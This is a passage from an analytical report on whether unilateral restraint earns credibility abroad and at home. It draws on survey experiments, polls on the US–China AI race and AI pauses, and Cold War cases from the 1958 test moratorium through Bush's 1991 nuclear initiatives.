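In both experiments, when Russia closed a single base, participants were 31 percentage points more likely to say that a dovish leader wanted peace than that a hawkish one did. But believing that the Russian leader was sincere did not always make people want to reciprocate. Those who thought he wanted peace were 16 points more likely to support closing American bases when the United States was stronger, but only 5 points more likely when it was weaker and would have stayed weaker.

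This supports part of Daryl Press's argument about crises, that power matters more than an adversary's record. A reputation for peaceful intentions helped the Russian leader only when Americans felt safe enough to act on it. Russia's small gesture failed when Russia was the stronger side locally, so a dominant power such as the United States might also struggle to reassure a weaker rival by holding back.

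Larger gestures worked better, as theories of costly signals predict. But closing seven of nine bases also left Russia weaker than the United States in the Arctic, so the jump from 18 to 44 percent may reflect the change in power as much as trust. The other experiment avoids much of this problem because the United States was ahead throughout, and there closing five bases instead of one raised support by only 8 points.

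A large sacrifice did not help hawks catch up with doves, although the researchers had expected it to because people had more doubts about hawks to begin with. When the United States was in the stronger position, the gap in perceived sincerity was still 28 points after the larger sacrifice. The researchers also found no evidence that Americans preferred to reciprocate doves because doves were easier to exploit.

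### What leaders risk with their own voters

With their own public, by contrast, hawks have an advantage over doves in making conciliatory moves. An old saying in American politics holds that only Nixon could go to China, because nobody could accuse such a firm anti-communist of being soft. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this idea in a series of survey experiments and found support for it.

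Mattes and Weeks (2018) described one experiment for general readers. In April and May 2017, they gave 1,200 Americans a story in which a fictional President Richards faced a tense dispute with China in the Arctic in 2027. Half read that he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that he left things as they were. The withdrawal raised disapproval of the president by 35 percentage points if he was known as a dove and by 12 points if he was known as a hawk.

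Participants then learned how China had responded. If it took advantage, both kinds of president lost support, and the dove lost significantly more. If it responded with friendship, the hawk won more approval than if he had done nothing, but voters still penalised the dove.

Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the difference. When a hawk chose a conciliatory policy, voters were more confident that it served the national interest, and they also came to see the hawk as more moderate. The same choice by a dove had less effect because voters already expected it.

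Together with the results on the Russian leader, this means that the leader who can most easily win support for restraint at home is the one the rival's public is least likely to believe. The most promising pair of leaders may therefore be a hawk in the country where voters are more suspicious and a dove in the other. Reagan and Gorbachev arguably fit this description. The experiments do not show how much each advantage would matter in practice, and a president could survive a 12-point rise in disapproval more easily than a rival's refusal to reciprocate.

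Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that doves can overcome their disadvantage by offering concessions in exchange for support. Their evidence is a formal model and two pairs of arms treaties, not surveys. In the model, a dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the other side cheated, so senators learn little from his signature about whether a treaty is safe. He needs an endorsement from a more hawkish senator who knows the subject. Other senators can trust this endorsement even when they know the president made concessions to get it, because the expert would have demanded more to support an unsafe treaty.

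When presidents make concessions to win senators' votes for an arms treaty, they usually promise military spending in areas the treaty does not limit. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter needed Senator Sam Nunn's support for SALT II, and Nunn asked for real increases in defence spending of at least 4 to 5 percent. Carter had proposed 3 percent and eventually offered about 4, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended any chance of ratification. President Barack Obama promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons, and the Senate approved his New START treaty by 71 votes to 26. Senators had unanimously approved a fairly similar treaty from President George W. Bush without a comparable spending promise.

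These treaties placed obligations on the other side as well. Kreps and colleagues assume that the senators who decide the vote would never want cuts that a rival did not match, so in their model unilateral restraint could not win approval on its merits. A president can often cancel a weapon without asking the Senate, but may still suffer for it later. Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber before he signed SALT II. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the decision "politically costly", because people took it as evidence that Carter was soft on defence and practised unilateral arms control.

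Offsetting restraint with other weapons could also undermine its effect abroad, since a rival would see new missiles along with the promised cuts. Kreps and colleagues found little sign of this, as neither the Soviet Union nor Russia seems to have objected to the extra spending that Carter and Obama offered.

Voters also disagree about what makes a bad reputation. In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018), Brutger and Kertzer used survey experiments and automated text analysis to study Americans' concerns about their country's image. Hawks worried that the United States would become known for inconsistency, while doves worried just as much that it would become known for belligerence and for intervening abroad.

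If the same holds for weapons programmes, the timing of restraint matters. Hawks should object less to a president who never promised a missile and declines to build it than to one who cancels it halfway through, because the first has not contradicted himself. Doves should welcome either decision. A president who announces a pause and then abandons it might lose support from both groups, for different reasons.

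### When others are already building

In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested how the argument that rivals will build a weapon anyway affects public support for restraint. He noted that earlier polls had found wide opposition to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, but had asked about them only in the abstract. Horowitz ran two survey experiments that added context. Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

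Public opposition to a weapon can be a poor guide to how people would judge a government that refused to build it. Someone may dislike autonomous weapons and still blame the president if a rival has them and the United States does not.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes an experiment on an AI arms race. All participants read that analysts believed such a race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that a race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

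Participants then considered whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this might worsen the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who supported cooperation were not noticeably less likely to support the buildup.

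Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent and made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The article quoting Hawking warned of the same war but had little effect. Either its appeal to common humanity distracted readers from the danger, or the effect depends on small details of wording and speaker. Either way, a government that wants support for restraint cannot rely on a general warning about arms races.

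The second statement also presents restraint more favorably than the real choice would, because it describes cooperation, in which China also acts. A participant could agree with it and still oppose an American pause that China ignored.

### Polls on leading in AI and slowing down

Several large American polls from 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict on how much people care whether their country wins the AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports strong public support for staying ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports less enthusiasm. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a Change Research poll in which most voters would accept the risk of losing the lead.

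| Poll | Sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | 72% chose 6 or more; 37% chose 10 |
| Swartz | 2,299 registered voters, March 2025 | Stricter rules, even if American firms become less competitive | A majority preferred stricter rules |
| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead may pass to China | A majority preferred stricter rules |
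| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | Importance of US leadership, in words | 43% extremely or very important; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |

Much of the apparent difference between the RAND and Pew results comes from which answers each organisation counted in its headline figure. RAND's 72 percent majority includes everyone who chose a number above the middle of the scale. Only 37 percent chose the top score, which meant that US leadership was "critical to U.S. national interest". Adding Pew's "somewhat important" answers to the stronger ones gives 77 percent, which is close to RAND's figure.

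Neither RAND nor Pew asked what people would give up to stay ahead, and respondents can easily say that both leadership and safety are important. Change Research made people choose between the two. Its March 2025 survey also found that most voters wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress, so many of those who chose stricter rules cared about the race too.

A change in public mood cannot explain much of the difference. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of hawkish foreign policy, reports that Gallup found a 19-point rise in Americans' favourable views of China between 2023 and 2026, which could have made falling behind seem less frightening. But Change Research found majority support for stricter rules in March 2025, the same season as RAND's survey, and again a year later.

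The wording of the trade-off probably helped the cautious side, because the rules were certain while the country would only "potentially" lose its lead. Many voters may also have doubted that the country had a lead. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, and only 12 percent thought the United States was. Stricter rules are also a much milder form of restraint than stopping development, so a voter who supports safety testing of AI products may not support a halt while China continues.

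Sponsors influence polls partly by choosing the subject. In March 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. The poll covered copyright as well as limits on AI, and both had more support than the view that America must lead China in technology. The answers may still be accurate, but a group with a different interest could have asked whether people would accept weaker defences in return for stronger copyright, and published a different headline. RAND ran its survey on its own initiative and paid for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts. It compared its results with the Trump administration's aim of AI dominance, which made agreement with that aim the natural finding to report.

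Opinions differ widely by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican called US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent on the Democratic side. So did 56 percent of people aged 65 and over, but only 26 percent of those under 30. Republicans were also more opposed to stricter rules in the Change Research survey, though more of them supported the rules than opposed them, even if the US might lose its lead. A president who slowed AI development would therefore face different risks depending on which voters he needed.

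People may also support restraint more readily when it mainly harms the rival. In an October 2023 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 71 percent of Americans disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China, and 18 percent approved (cited in Corvino and Li 2024, *Survey*). American voters may see a refusal to sell chips as a way of competing, even though Nvidia gives up income.

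In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at two leading Chinese universities, Peking and Tsinghua. They asked whether the students would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. About 35 percent agreed and 43 percent disagreed. Eighty percent expected AI to do more good than harm, but 61 percent rejected the statement that it would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

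American polls in 2023 had found more support for a pause. The polling firm YouGov found 58 to 61 percent in favour, depending on the wording, while Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51 percent. The difference may be partly because YouGov told people that more than a thousand technology leaders backed the idea, while Rethink Priorities said "some" did.

The gap between the American and Chinese results is harder to interpret. The Chinese sample consisted of elite students, while the American polls covered adults in general, and AI progressed rapidly in the year between them. The students also had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which could have discouraged answers that the government would dislike. Corvino and Li point out that strong support for cooperation matches official Chinese policy. And since the proposed pause was worldwide, the results do not show how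 the students would judge the United States if it stopped alone. They might admire its caution, suspect a trick or welcome the chance to catch up.

### From answers to decisions

The participants in these studies were ordinary people imagining decisions that leaders make. In the Russian scenario study, participants who resembled politicians in age, sex, education, income and political interest did not answer differently from the others, with few exceptions. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer has compared many earlier experiments and found that elites and the public usually react similarly.

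For his dissertation, *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022), Schwartz combined experiments on the general public and members of the British Parliament with historical cases and statistics. He found that backing down harms a state's reputation for resolve, other things being equal. But fighting can harm it too if the public grows tired of war, and this loss can cancel out what the state gained by standing firm. Schwartz studied conflicts, where backing down means yielding to an opponent. A state that declines to build a weapon before anyone has challenged it may not look weak in the same way.

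Even when leaders reason like the public, they know more. A president has intelligence reports on a rival's factories and may have met its leader several times. This knowledge could make a general reputation as a hawk or dove less important, and could make the president's opinion of the rival harder to change.

Participants in the Arctic experiments were told exactly how many bases each side had and who was stronger, but real voters often miss such events altogether. In December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. With so few people following the treaty, senators had little reason to fear voting against it, and Obama still had to offer new nuclear spending to win enough votes.

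A rise in disapproval can also matter less than it appears. Someone who disapproves of a troop withdrawal may still vote for the president who ordered it because of the economy. The Human Artistry Campaign called limits on AI "a vote-moving issue", but people who say an issue will affect their vote are only predicting how they will vote.

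## Cases in which restraint earned standing: 1963, 1969 and 1991

In 1963, 1969 and 1991, an American president showed restraint first, won praise abroad and drew some response from Moscow. John F. Kennedy stopped nuclear tests in the atmosphere, Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and George H. W. Bush withdrew most of the country's short-range nuclear weapons. But many of each president's own officials thought the country could spare what he gave up, and relations with Moscow were already good by 1991. Restraint may therefore have contributed less to the results than its supporters claim.

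### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that he, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had agreed to hold talks in Moscow on a treaty banning nuclear tests. To show good faith, he pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, as quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech.

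Kennedy was giving up less than it seemed, because American underground tests could continue and the country was not ready to test in the atmosphere. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a top-secret paper from that summer, Kennedy announced the halt partly because officials expected the Soviets to begin a new atmospheric series soon, while the United States could not do so until the summer of 1964. For about a year, the halt would require the United States to give up almost nothing, but it put pressure on the Soviets to give up tests they seemed about to carry out. Washington also kept the option of testing in the atmosphere. A State Department list of documents includes decisions on overseas atmospheric tests from a meeting on 18 June, eight days after the speech.

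Kennedy and his speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, kept the text of the speech from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment, in case they tried to stop it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. Moscow had some warning because Kennedy's team had informally consulted Soviet officials, as Matthew Bunn (2023) points out in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*.

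Within four days the White House had a summary of the foreign press from Edward R. Murrow, the head of the United States Information Agency. Murrow (1963), in *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)*, reported that Indian newspapers praised the speech as dramatic and statesmanlike and that two leading Cairo papers were optimistic. The government-controlled Ghanaian Times called the passage on the test ban one of the most conciliatory statements any statesman had made about peace, but said many people would "giggle" at Kennedy's claim that Soviet expansion was the main cause of world tension.

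France was the exception. Most French papers accused Kennedy and Khrushchev of trying to "slam the door of the nuclear club" and attributed the speech to the two Western leaders' troubles at home. France had begun testing only in 1960 and had more to lose from a ban than countries with no nuclear programme.

These reactions preceded the treaty, so its later success cannot explain them. However, the newspapers were judging the whole speech, and the halt was only one part of it.

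The Soviet government stopped jamming Voice of America for the speech, and Pravda and Izvestia printed the full text. On 26 July Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt". Negotiators had initialled the treaty the day before, so he had good reason to be gracious. Stopping the jamming is better evidence of respect, since it let Soviet listeners hear an American president sounding reasonable.

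### Etzioni's experiment and the missile crisis

The Portland magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) recounts that Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after the speech, and that the two governments agreed within ten days of it to set up a hotline. The Soviet Union also paused its nuclear tests. It did not announce the pause, which made it hard to interpret, and on 21 June Kennedy wrote to Macmillan about a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, a Soviet test site. On 2 July Khrushchev publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in those three environments, on 5 August.

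The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of the idea behind Charles Osgood's GRIT plan. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) he argued that the critics' warnings had not come true. But the Soviets began to offer their own initiatives, and Washington had to match them or spoil the new mood. By the autumn the administration thought Western hopes were too high. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was close. On this account, Kennedy's restraint stalled because of allies and voters, even though the Soviets were cooperating.

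Kennedy was probably not deliberately following Osgood. *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013), also by Matthew Bunn, says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. In a 2021 article on GRIT, Bidgood notes two entries for the book in a guide to Kennedy's papers, but these prove only that it reached his files. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

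The halt also broke one of Osgood's rules, because it depended on what other states did. George Bunn and David Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, therefore class it as conditional reciprocity, in which one side acts only if the other does something specific in return. They think the language of the speech was closer to GRIT, since Kennedy was trying to change how the Soviets saw the United States. Conditions make a leader harder to attack at home, because he can end the restraint as soon as the rival cheats, but they may also make the gesture less effective at changing the rival's opinion.

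A rival explanation is that the missile crisis mattered more than Kennedy's restraint. Shortly before Christmas 1962, six months before Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev wrote to him that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). The two leaders had already settled the crisis with a partly secret deal to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba and American ones from Turkey. They had also agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy announced them.

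Khrushchev had other reasons to sign. The CIA's *The New Phase of Soviet Policy* (1963), written four days after the signing, judged that he wanted lower tension so he could move resources to the civilian economy and that the treaty was useful to him in his quarrel with China.

The crisis explains why both men wanted an agreement, and the decision to leave out underground tests helps explain why they reached one in July 1963. Talks on a complete ban had failed again after the crisis because the two sides could not agree on inspections inside the Soviet Union. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had previously offered, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The limited treaty avoided this dispute because it covered only the other kinds of test, which each side could largely check for with its own instruments.

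Kennedy's officials did not think that the speech had opened the way to a treaty either. At a meeting on 13 June, Harriman was not optimistic about the Moscow talks, and others were even more pessimistic about the value of a partial ban. By then the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and a senior adviser, Llewellyn Thompson, had apparently raised an atmospheric ban with the Soviet ambassador, arguing that it would help stop other countries from getting the bomb. Officials began to take the idea much more seriously after Khrushchev's public offer in July. The speech may have encouraged that offer, but private diplomacy and the deadlock over inspections could also explain it.

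Kennedy's gain in standing is easier to attribute to the speech, because foreign newspapers responded directly to it. There is less evidence that he gained a lasting reputation with the Soviet government. After his death, the American and Soviet governments cut their production of nuclear material and held down military spending. The Soviet Union withdrew some 20,000 troops from East Germany, and the United States withdrew 14,000 from West Germany. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". Matthew Bunn points out that the experiment lasted longer than Etzioni thought, because Etzioni missed the steps taken under President Lyndon Johnson.

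Nobody verified these cuts, though officials consulted informally before each announcement. Such cooperation faded after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964 and the Vietnam War escalated. Whatever trust Kennedy and Khrushchev had built seems to have been partly personal, and their successors did not fully inherit it.

The treaty lasted, but it did not end the arms race, and the superpowers went on testing underground. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that pressure on both sides for more testing helped shape the treaty's terms.

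### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those designed to make people ill without killing them. It would keep only defensive research, such as work on immunisation. He also supported the principles of a British draft treaty against the weapons. The United States had already promised not to be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, and Nixon extended that promise to incapacitating ones.

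At the time many people were criticising the United States for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Soviet diplomats called it "a crime against humanity". At home, open-air tests of the nerve agent VX and the dumping of chemical weapons at sea had caused public controversy. In late October American diplomats feared "considerable difficulties" at the United Nations if the government did not settle its policy.

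Giving up biological weapons was a way to answer the critics with relatively little military loss. The National Security Council had seen little military value in them, and the President's Science Advisory Committee had explained that germs acted slowly, spread unpredictably, worked unreliably in the field and did not keep well in storage. The army, however, had calculated from large trials on land and at sea that a large-scale attack could work. But the country had only a limited stock, and it kept its nuclear and chemical weapons.

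The United States, with its large nuclear arsenal, also stood to gain from a ban on weapons that poorer countries could afford. In 1964 the CIA had reported that even many less developed countries faced few obstacles to acquiring some biological or chemical weapons.

A year after the announcement, Alva Myrdal, Sweden's disarmament ambassador, praised Nixon's decision at the United Nations as the "only one item of true disarmament involving any elimination of weapons from ..." since the Second World War. She was also criticizing the superpowers, whose treaties until then had mostly restricted future activity without reducing existing weapons. The United States did not begin destroying its stocks until eight months later, so she was praising a promise it had yet to carry out.

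Myrdal praised the decision despite the weapons' low value because a state was getting rid of a whole kind of weapon, which was unusual. But the decision hardly weakened the United States, and a rival's general staff would be more interested in that.

The renunciation did not end the criticism over Vietnam either, because other states could welcome it while condemning the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were still using there. Non-aligned states had proposed a UN resolution that would treat both as covered by the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. A week after Nixon's announcement, White House staff were still dealing with the problem, and in December the General Assembly adopted the resolution over American opposition.

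The government then made an effort to show that it had kept its word. In July 1971 it began to destroy the stocks and convert the facilities, with wide press coverage. It also published more of its research, and the Soviet health minister accepted its invitation to visit a converted site. The government had apparently not approached Moscow privately before the announcement, so it had to rely on these measures to reassure the Soviet Union.

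Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons. In August 1970 American officials saw signs that the Soviets might accept a separate biological ban, and by March 1971 the Soviet Union had proposed one. The two countries presented identical drafts on 5 August 1971, and states signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in 1972.

Nixon's decision made this easier, since the United States could hardly have led a campaign against weapons it was still producing. Wider relations between the two governments also mattered. They had opened talks on long-range nuclear weapons a week before Nixon's announcement, and they seem to have used the biological treaty as a step towards agreements they thought more important. According to a historian whom Bidgood and Revill cite, they "gutted" the British draft in the process.

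Nixon privately thought little of the convention and left the renunciation out of his memoirs. He had wanted to be known as a peacemaker, and said in his inaugural address that history could bestow no greater honour. Nixon did not need to be sincere to earn Myrdal's praise, because the disarmament was real whatever his motive. The same was not true of building trust with the Soviet military.

### The secret Soviet programme

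The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that concealed much of the work, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible.

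One explanation is opportunism, which the deterrence model of rivalry predicts when one side disarms alone. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect, and a state that kept its weapons after its rival had destroyed its own would have an advantage.

Another is that the Soviet military never believed the Americans had stopped. Sergei Rogov, who directed Russia's leading institute for the study of the United States, told Western researchers that nothing Washington did would have persuaded the military to believe American assurances. Some Russian scholars still maintain that American biological weapons research continued after 1969. Such claims are convenient for people defending the Soviet record, but they also fit Jonathan Mercer's argument that observers explain away an enemy's good behaviour.

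Soviet intelligence could see that the Americans were destroying stocks of biological weapons and converting buildings, but this could not rule out a smaller secret programme elsewhere, which would be much easier to hide than a missile base. Soviet officers who thought highly of such weapons may also have found it hard to believe that the Americans had judged the weapons nearly useless.

The two explanations are compatible, since different officials could have held different views and a state can cheat because it expects its rival to cheat. Nixon's decision neither started the Soviet programme, which was decades old, nor stopped it, and it failed to persuade the people who most needed convincing that the United States was honest. This failure had limited military consequences for the United States, which still had its nuclear deterrent.

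### Bush's nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced on television that he would scrap or withdraw most US short-range nuclear weapons. He said he would go ahead whatever the Soviet Union did, but invited it to take similar steps. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on television on 5 October. Historians call these steps the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
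|---|---|---|
| **Short-range weapons on land** | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines; withdraw air defence warheads and eliminate some |
| **Short-range weapons at sea** | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many and store the rest | Remove them from surface ships and multipurpose submarines; destroy some and store the rest |
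| **Alert levels** | Stand down bombers and the land-based missiles due for retirement under START | Stand down bombers and 503 land-based missiles |
| **New missiles** | Cancel two mobile long-range missiles and a short-range missile for bombers | Stop work on a small mobile long-range missile and a short-range missile for bombers |
| **Additional steps** | Put strategic forces under one command | Do the same; retire three more submarines; stop nuclear tests for a year |

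START was the treaty on long-range weapons that the two presidents had signed in July. According to Bunn and Holloway, Bush planned to dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store over 1,000 others in the United States, while the Soviet Union was expected to withdraw more than 10,000 weapons. A few hundred American bombs stayed in Western Europe.

Few people in Washington wanted to keep everything on Bush's list. The navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told NATO's secretary general that one of the cancelled missiles was "a terrible program". The Gulf War had just shown what precise conventional weapons could do, and the government had already dropped plans for new nuclear artillery shells. Bush could also have reversed his first step, which was only to bring weapons home.

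Bush took more care over the announcement than Nixon had. That morning James Collins, the senior American diplomat in Moscow, briefed Gorbachev in person and apparently left a written summary. Bush then telephoned Gorbachev to discuss the plan. He also contacted the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, and spoke to Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, before going on television. Gorbachev returned the courtesy on 5 October, telephoning Bush before making his own speech.

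Gorbachev praised the American initiative, but many senior Soviet officials doubted that it was genuine. His foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, recorded that they had to be persuaded to respond positively. The prospect of saving money may have helped, as the Soviet economy was in crisis and one official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Self-interest also limited the Soviet response. Gorbachev's government seriously considered giving up all its nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

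Bidgood and Revill cannot tell whether the private briefing, the presidents' good relationship or the size of the cuts did most to stop Moscow from dismissing the cuts as propaganda. Relations between the two governments had changed before Bush spoke. They had worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, had dissolved in July 1991.

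Gorbachev's own restraint contributed to that change. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without requiring anything in return. Bunn and Holloway believe this move had more important long-term results than any other unilateral measure they studied, including Bush's. At home, military leaders complained that the West had not done enough in return, and many people who thought he had given away too much supported the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

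The coup was Bush's main reason for acting, and its failure weakened the opponents who might have stopped Gorbachev from responding. Part of the Soviet response was already under way, because the Soviet Union had begun withdrawing short-range weapons from its outlying republics before Bush made his offer.

Even so, Bush's initiative probably affected what Gorbachev did. The two lists are very similar, down to the withdrawal of naval weapons and the unified command, and Gorbachev produced his in eight days. Shared fears and a shortage of money might have led him to make cuts eventually, but would not by themselves have produced such a close match. Bush could coordinate with a government that already had some trust in him, so 1991 is a weak test of whether restraint can create trust between enemies. Bidgood nevertheless counts both Kennedy's and Bush's initiatives as examples of GRIT.

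Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin did the same the next day. The initiatives helped the two countries negotiate START II, a treaty on long-range weapons that never entered into force. Gorbachev's one-year halt to nuclear tests prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose an American one, which became law in October 1992. The Reagan administration had refused to match a similar Soviet halt a few years earlier, when the Cold War was still under way and the United States was developing new weapons.

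Bunn calls the 1991 initiatives the fastest nuclear reductions ever made. They were fast partly because Bush could order them as commander-in-chief, without asking the Senate to approve a treaty, and because nobody had to negotiate inspections. But without inspections, it was uncertain what each side had really done. In 1998 the United States and Russia were reportedly dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year, but they had no comprehensive agreement on how to count or verify them. Talks on international monitoring of a Russian store for the dismantled parts had also not succeeded.

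Bunn and Holloway warned at the time that the lack of verification could make similar initiatives harder to defend politically. Moscow never adopted all the measures Bush had proposed, and no treaty has since limited the short-range weapons the two presidents promised to withdraw or destroy.

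## Cases in which restraint was dismissed or brought blame: 1958 to 1987

The Soviet Union halted all its nuclear tests in 1958, five years before Kennedy stopped testing in the atmosphere, but got little credit for it in Washington. The same thing happened when it halted testing again in 1985. Between the two halts, President Jimmy Carter cancelled or postponed three American programmes and was blamed for it, with much of the blame coming from Congress and allies.

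### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, Eisenhower (1958) found it "peculiar" that the Soviets promised a halt "in bold headlines" after tests of "unprecedented intensity", while reserving "in small type" the right to resume. The day before, he had considered answering with a proposal for a UN conference, which he thought might "make Khrushchev squirm", according to a State Department note on the exchange.

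Eisenhower reciprocated despite his suspicion. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of superpower cooperation by an American research organisation, describes the argument inside his administration. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that much of the world opposed American testing, and that this shielded the Soviets from pressure to accept other American proposals. The president's science adviser, James Killian, thought a pause would favour the United States because it was ahead in weapons design, while the Pentagon expected military harm. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were to open in Geneva.

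Both sides then hurried to test before the deadline. Eisenhower had already enlarged the American summer series in case he decided on a pause. The Soviets, whose halt had lasted about six months, carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November. Moscow radio said they had been "forced to resume". Time's *The Atom Tumult Fallout* quoted a journalist at the United Nations who said students of Soviet diplomacy increasingly believed that Moscow had never meant its halt to last.

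In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that two late Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would still refrain from testing "for the time being". The Soviets also stopped testing, and the pause lasted almost three years.

The nuclear test moratorium rested on increasingly loose promises. In August 1959 the Soviet Union promised not to test as long as the United States and Britain did not. Eisenhower let the American pledge expire at the end of that year. The United States then considered itself free to test, but Eisenhower (1959) promised in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* to announce any resumption in advance. Neither side could be sure that the other was complying. The last American tests had suggested that detectors could miss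 underground explosions of up to 20 kilotons, well above the previous expert estimate of about five. The Americans therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet territory than the Soviet Union would accept.

As a treaty began to look unlikely, the two governments paid more attention to who would take the blame. In February 1959 Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, told a White House meeting that American tactics should now aim to keep the Soviets from blaming the United States for the failure. After a bitter meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, Kennedy told congressional leaders that he needed to end the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible".

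Khrushchev solved this problem for him on 30 August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded the first bomb two days later, and more than 40 tests followed in about two months. In its official statement, reproduced in Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023), the Soviet government again claimed that it had been "forced" to act, this time by the "imperialist countries".

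The State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) records American intelligence agencies' view that the Soviet military wanted tests for missile defence, and that Western firmness over Berlin contributed to the Soviet decision to resume testing, probably made in late July. The State Department's fuller *Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) adds that earlier in the year Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take "the onus". Fear of blame may therefore have helped to keep both sides from testing for a few months.

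### The reaction at Belgrade

The leaders of some 25 non-aligned countries, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, opened a conference in Belgrade on the day of the first Soviet test. Many had spent years calling for an end to testing, and American officials expected them to be furious. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that the Soviet announcement was "not a blow; it is a bonanza". Stevenson's *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations* (1961) proposed putting off any final decision on American tests until the UN had debated the Soviet ones, which would take until about mid-October.

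The first reactions supported him. Murrow told Kennedy that all the press comment he had received from outside the Soviet and Chinese bloc was hostile to Moscow's decision. Even Borba, Yugoslavia's official Communist newspaper, wrote that Moscow's reasons did not justify it.

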